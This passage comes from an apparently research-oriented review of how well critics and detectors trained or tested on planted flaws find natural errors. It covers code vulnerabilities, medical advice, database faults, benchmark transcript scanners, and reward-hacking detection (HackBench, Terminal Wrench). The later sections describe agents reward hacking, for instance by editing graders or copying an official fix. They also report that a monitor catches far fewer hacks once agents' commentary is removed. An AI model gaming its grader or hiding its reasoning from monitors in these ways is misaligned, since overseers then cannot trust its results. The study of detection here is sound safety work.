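The systems found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% at the semifinal. They also found 18 real flaws, and every team found at least one, so their success was not limited to flaws planted for the contest. But nobody knows how many real flaws they missed, so the figures don't establish whether they were equally good at finding both kinds. The 18 would be 86% of the real flaws if the software contained 21, but 9% if it contained 200.

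The planted flaws were more realistic than most planted flaws are. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that people made most of them by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities but making them new so that language models could not have seen them in training. A few were real flaws that the organisers had already come across, so the "planted" column isn't purely artificial.

The contest is weaker evidence about critics that only read code. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or behave abnormally, which removes most false alarms. The systems also used fuzzers, which try huge numbers of inputs in search of a failure, and two of the seven teams relied on them to find flaws. The language models came largely from commercial providers, so the results don't show what training on planted flaws would add.

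The code surrounding planted flaws still differed from the code surrounding real ones. In challenges based on a proposed code change, the changes with planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. The changes without planted flaws, which the organisers included only as places to look for real flaws, ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. A system could have guessed from the size of a change whether it contained a planted flaw. Training data built this way should also include large changes with planted flaws and small changes that are sound.

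## Transfer to real errors in text, advice and agent records

For code, researchers could measure transfer because bug fixes supplied labeled natural errors. Such labels are scarcer for medical advice, factual writing and records of AI agents' work. Several of the medical and scientific tests described earlier, including MedPRMBench and the test of ProReviewer, used planted errors, so they don't measure how many natural errors a critic would find. CriticGPT found natural errors in ChatGPT answers rated "flawless", most of which weren't code, but nobody knows how many it missed.

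### What a test on natural errors would take

Invented citations are probably the easiest natural errors to test on, because catalogue searches can settle many of the labels. The best model in Naser's study invented 11.4% of its references, so about 2,600 of its references should include about 300 invented ones. Catching all of them would show that a critic's recall is at least about 99%. But these errors come from a model that couldn't search. A critic reviewing a search agent's reports will more often encounter real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for, and these take longer to label.

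Severe errors in medical advice, taken together, are also common enough to test a critic's recall on natural cases. At the lowest rate in the NOHARM study, 2.9%, about 2,000 cases would contain 59 severe errors, enough to show 95% recall if the critic caught them all. About 47 of the 59 would be omissions, so the test would provide little evidence about its recall on wrong doses. A tenfold overdose occurs roughly once in 8,600 cases by the earlier estimate, so collecting 59 would take about 500,000 cases. For an error this rare, a developer will probably have to infer the critic's recall on natural cases from its recall on planted errors.

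### When success on synthetic data says nothing about real data

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, examine this kind of inference mathematically. They consider a classifier trained only on synthetic examples to sort examples into two classes, such as sound and flawed. They assume that an example has the same probability of each label in the synthetic and real data, so the two differ only in how often each example appears. Training data for critics can violate this assumption, for instance when a harmless edit is labelled as a flaw.

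The favourable case is one in which the synthetic data can contain everything that occurs in real use. Let $w(x)$ be how many times as likely an example $x$ is in real use as in the synthetic data. If $w(x)$ never exceeds $K$, then

$$\text{real error rate} \le K \times \text{synthetic error rate}$$

Suppose omitted tests are 20 times as common in real advice as in the synthetic training data, and nothing else differs in frequency by a larger factor. A critic that misjudges 1% of synthetic answers could then misjudge up to 20% of real ones.

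Odunlami and colleagues prove that more synthetic data helps in this case, but possibly very slowly. If $w$ has an upper limit and the model is flexible enough to represent the right answer, their bound on the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of synthetic examples. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. If $w$ has no upper limit but the average of its square is finite, the bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/8}$, and halving it takes 256 times as much. Real training may do better than these bounds.

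In the unfavourable case, some real examples never occur in the synthetic data. Suppose two critics trained on planted dosing errors judge doses identically, but only one also reports omitted medical tests. If the synthetic data contain no omissions, both critics get the same score on every synthetic test set, however large. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible class of models includes one that is almost perfect on the synthetic data and almost as bad as possible on the real examples those data don't cover. This can happen even when the synthetic and real examples are very close by a standard measure of distance.

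For a critic, the gap in coverage puts limits on what a developer can conclude. If the planted types cover a share $c$ of natural errors, and the critic's recall on those is $R_c$, its overall recall lies between

$$cR_c \quad\text{and}\quad cR_c + (1-c)$$

In the earlier example where 9 of 60 natural errors fit no planted type, $c$ is 85%. With $R_c$ at 90%, overall recall could be from 76.5% to 91.5%, and more testing on the same planted types would not narrow the range. The range also assumes that the critic finds natural errors of a covered type as easily as planted ones, which the experiments on code give reason to doubt.

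To show that the worst case can exist in practice, the researchers used four image generators to produce 32,200 counterparts to real photographs. They then deliberately built a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the real ones. Among models trained in the ordinary way, however, those with fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to have fewer on real images. A good score on planted flaws is therefore some evidence of a good critic, but not a guarantee, because the link between synthetic and real errors is only a tendency among ordinarily trained models.

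The researchers recover a guarantee by assuming that both the classifier's output and the true odds of each label change only gradually between similar examples. The remaining risk then comes from real examples that are too far from any synthetic one. The assumption of gradual change fits some errors badly. Changing 20 mg to 200 mg adds one character but can make sound advice lethal, so similar wording is almost no evidence that two pieces of advice are equally safe. The assumption is more plausible if the critic represents each dose relative to the safe maximum for that patient.

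### Same ranking, different scores

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) offers a small test of what planted faults can predict. The researchers gave AI agents a symptom in a database system and asked them to find its cause. In one case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the expected $127 million because a table several steps earlier supplies the previous day's exchange rates. A program planted most of the faults. The researchers also collected real incidents in which the symptom appears before a known fix and disappears after it.

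They made two comparisons, each with three models:

| Model | Cause found, planted faults | Cause found, real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| *First comparison, 10 real incidents* | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| *Second comparison, 40 real incidents* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

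The models ranked in the same order on planted faults as on real ones. In the first comparison, this held even though the two sets had no fault types in common. The planted faults were mostly structural, such as duplicate keys, while nearly all the real ones were queries whose logic didn't match what the user wanted. The rankings probably agreed because both tests require the same general skills, such as reading a database's structure and tracing a figure back to its source. A developer could therefore use planted faults to choose the better of two critics.

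The scores themselves don't carry over. GPT-5.6 Sol did about 1.4 times as well on real incidents as on planted faults, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did about one-eighth as well. A developer who used the first model's ratio to predict the second model's success rate on real incidents would have expected 59%, but it solved 2 of 40 (5%). Recall is a score of this kind, so developers can't estimate it from planted flaws without natural cases to check it against. As in the bug-fixing tests, the agents also knew from the start that something was wrong, but a critic doesn't.

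Even the evidence on ranking is weak. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six by chance. Agreement was also likely because GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o mini at almost everything. Developers more often need to compare two versions of the same critic, and these results don't show that tests with planted flaws can distinguish models so close in ability.

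The scores are also uncertain because there were only ten incidents. Each model tried each incident twice, so GPT-5's 70% means 14 successes in 20 attempts. If all 20 attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 48% to 85% for GPT-5 and about 26% to 66% for GPT-5 mini. Two attempts at the same incident aren't independent, so the true intervals are wider. The second comparison has more incidents, but its planted faults came from a broader set of databases than its real ones, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

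Kwok and colleagues also found that agents can sometimes identify planted faults by guessing. In a test of seven models, 75 of 431 correct answers came from agents that had looked at less than half of the expected evidence. All 75 involved faults that raised an explicit error, and an error message can name the column that someone renamed. None of the 105 correct answers about silent faults came from agents that had looked at so little evidence. Nearly all the real incidents in the first comparison were silent, so error messages would be little help to a critic that had learned to rely on them.

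When the researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on reference solutions, the share of its correct answers that lacked evidence rose from 16.3% to 52.1%. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded inspecting the evidence lowered that share to 5.4% and raised accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7%. The tests again used planted faults. Kwok and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure transfer directly by training on planted faults and testing on held-out real incidents, but they haven't run it.

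### Scanners developed partly on synthetic violations

AI agents leave transcripts of their reasoning, commands and results, which can be far too long for people to read in full. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners that read such transcripts for signs that a benchmark is faulty. A scanner here is a language model with a detailed prompt. It looks for one of four problems:

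- The agent could see the answer.
- A tool failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.
- The agent could pass by guessing.
- The instructions left the required answer format unclear.

The team ran into the usual shortage, because its development transcripts contained few clear violations. It therefore altered some tasks and prompts to create synthetic ones and revised the scanners' prompts using both kinds. It then froze the prompts and tested them only on transcripts without synthetic violations:

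| Problem | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Sonnet 4.6: recall | Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | 62 | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear format | 20 | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Guessing | 19 | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Tool failure | 10 | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

The scanners found serious problems that occurred naturally. In one transcript, an agent working on a SWE-bench Verified task found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. But recall varied so much between problems and between models that a single average would be misleading. The small numbers add to the uncertainty. For example, GPT-5.4's 95% interval for tool failures runs from 42% to 100%.

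The row for unclear formats shows why the random checks described earlier matter. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, an apparent recall of 70%. But reviewers had read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, and when Mohl and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell to 25%. Even the corrected figures may be somewhat too high, because the reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts while making their own.

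This is a fair test on natural cases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic ones. The team reports no scores on synthetic violations, so readers can't calculate how much recall the scanners lost on natural transcripts. The team also didn't compare these scanners with ones developed without synthetic data. Because it only revised prompts, the results may not apply to a critic whose parameters change in training.

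Many false alarms came from unfamiliar settings, one of the three mismatches seen in code. The GPT-5.4 scanner often reported missing software as a tool failure in a benchmark that requires the agent to install it. In another benchmark, the agent talks to a simulated customer, which no development transcript had included, and this scanner mistook the customer's messages for leaked information. Both scanners also flagged nearly every transcript from a security benchmark in which the task is to find hidden information. Adding more synthetic violations probably wouldn't fix these mistakes, but adding transcripts without violations from more kinds of benchmarks might.

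### HackBench

An agent can also cheat on purpose. In reward hacking, it raises its score without doing the task, for example by editing the program that grades it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which tests whether a model can identify the exact commands that carry out a hack. It has 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with synthetic ones. The median transcript has 264 commands, one of which is part of a hack.

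The researchers added synthetic hacks because natural ones were rare when the instructions forbade cheating, and the few they found were of only a few types, such as made-up results. The model GLM-5.2 made each synthetic hack by inserting commands into a real transcript and then changing any later output that the commands would have affected. Two other models checked the result, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed.

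Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight models tested. On average, it found 72.6% of the hacking commands in a transcript, and 69.7% of the commands it reported were hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.6%, but only 54.8% of the commands it reported were hacks. GLM-5.2 came last, finding 33.0%, although it had written the synthetic hacks. Every transcript contains a hack, so these figures don't show how often the models would report hacking in a transcript that has none.

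Li and colleagues report one score for both kinds of hack together, so it is unclear how well performance on synthetic hacks transfers to natural ones. Natural hacks make up only 24% of the transcripts. Claude Opus 5's average recall would be the same if it had found 64% of the synthetic hacking commands and all of the natural ones, or 96% of the synthetic ones and none of the natural ones. Neither extreme is likely, but the published average doesn't rule them out. The researchers have released the transcripts, so scoring the two groups separately should take little work.

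A separate score for natural hacks would still need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for possible natural hacks before people checked them, so the benchmark leaves out any that it missed. The remaining natural hacks are therefore easier to detect than an unscreened set would be, especially for GPT-5.6 Sol itself. With 41 cases, the score would also be imprecise.

### Prompted and unprompted misbehaviour

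A developer can get more examples of cheating by telling an agent to cheat. The agent then carries out the whole hack itself, so the transcript has no inserted commands. But an agent that follows an instruction to cheat may discuss its plan openly, while one that cheats unprompted may describe the same commands as ordinary progress. A detector trained on transcripts of instructed cheating could learn to look for that discussion.

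*Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 transcripts of agents exploiting flawed tasks, shows how much that discussion can matter. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each transcript was, first in full and then with all the agent's commentary removed. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest transcripts, it caught 82% of the hacks in full transcripts but only 44% in stripped ones. A common overall measure, the probability that a hack scores higher than an honest transcript, fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, so it greatly understated the loss. When only the explicit mentions of hacking were removed, detection fell most for exploits that resembled legitimate work, such as replacing the required algorithm with a simpler one.

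This experiment didn't compare prompted with unprompted hacks, so it shows only how recall could fall if the two kinds differ in what the agent writes. They may also differ in type, because an agent told to cheat can work through a list, whereas the natural hacks Li and colleagues found were of a few types.

A direct test needs examples of both prompted and unprompted cheating on similar tasks. One possible source is MALT, a dataset of natural and prompted behaviours from the AI evaluation organisation METR. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, cites it. A developer could train a detector on the prompted cases alone, set its threshold on honest transcripts, and compare its recall on new prompted and unprompted cases of the same type. If recall differed, the developer could repeat the comparison with the agents' commentary removed. If the gap then nearly disappeared,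 the detector had probably been relying on what agents write when told to cheat.
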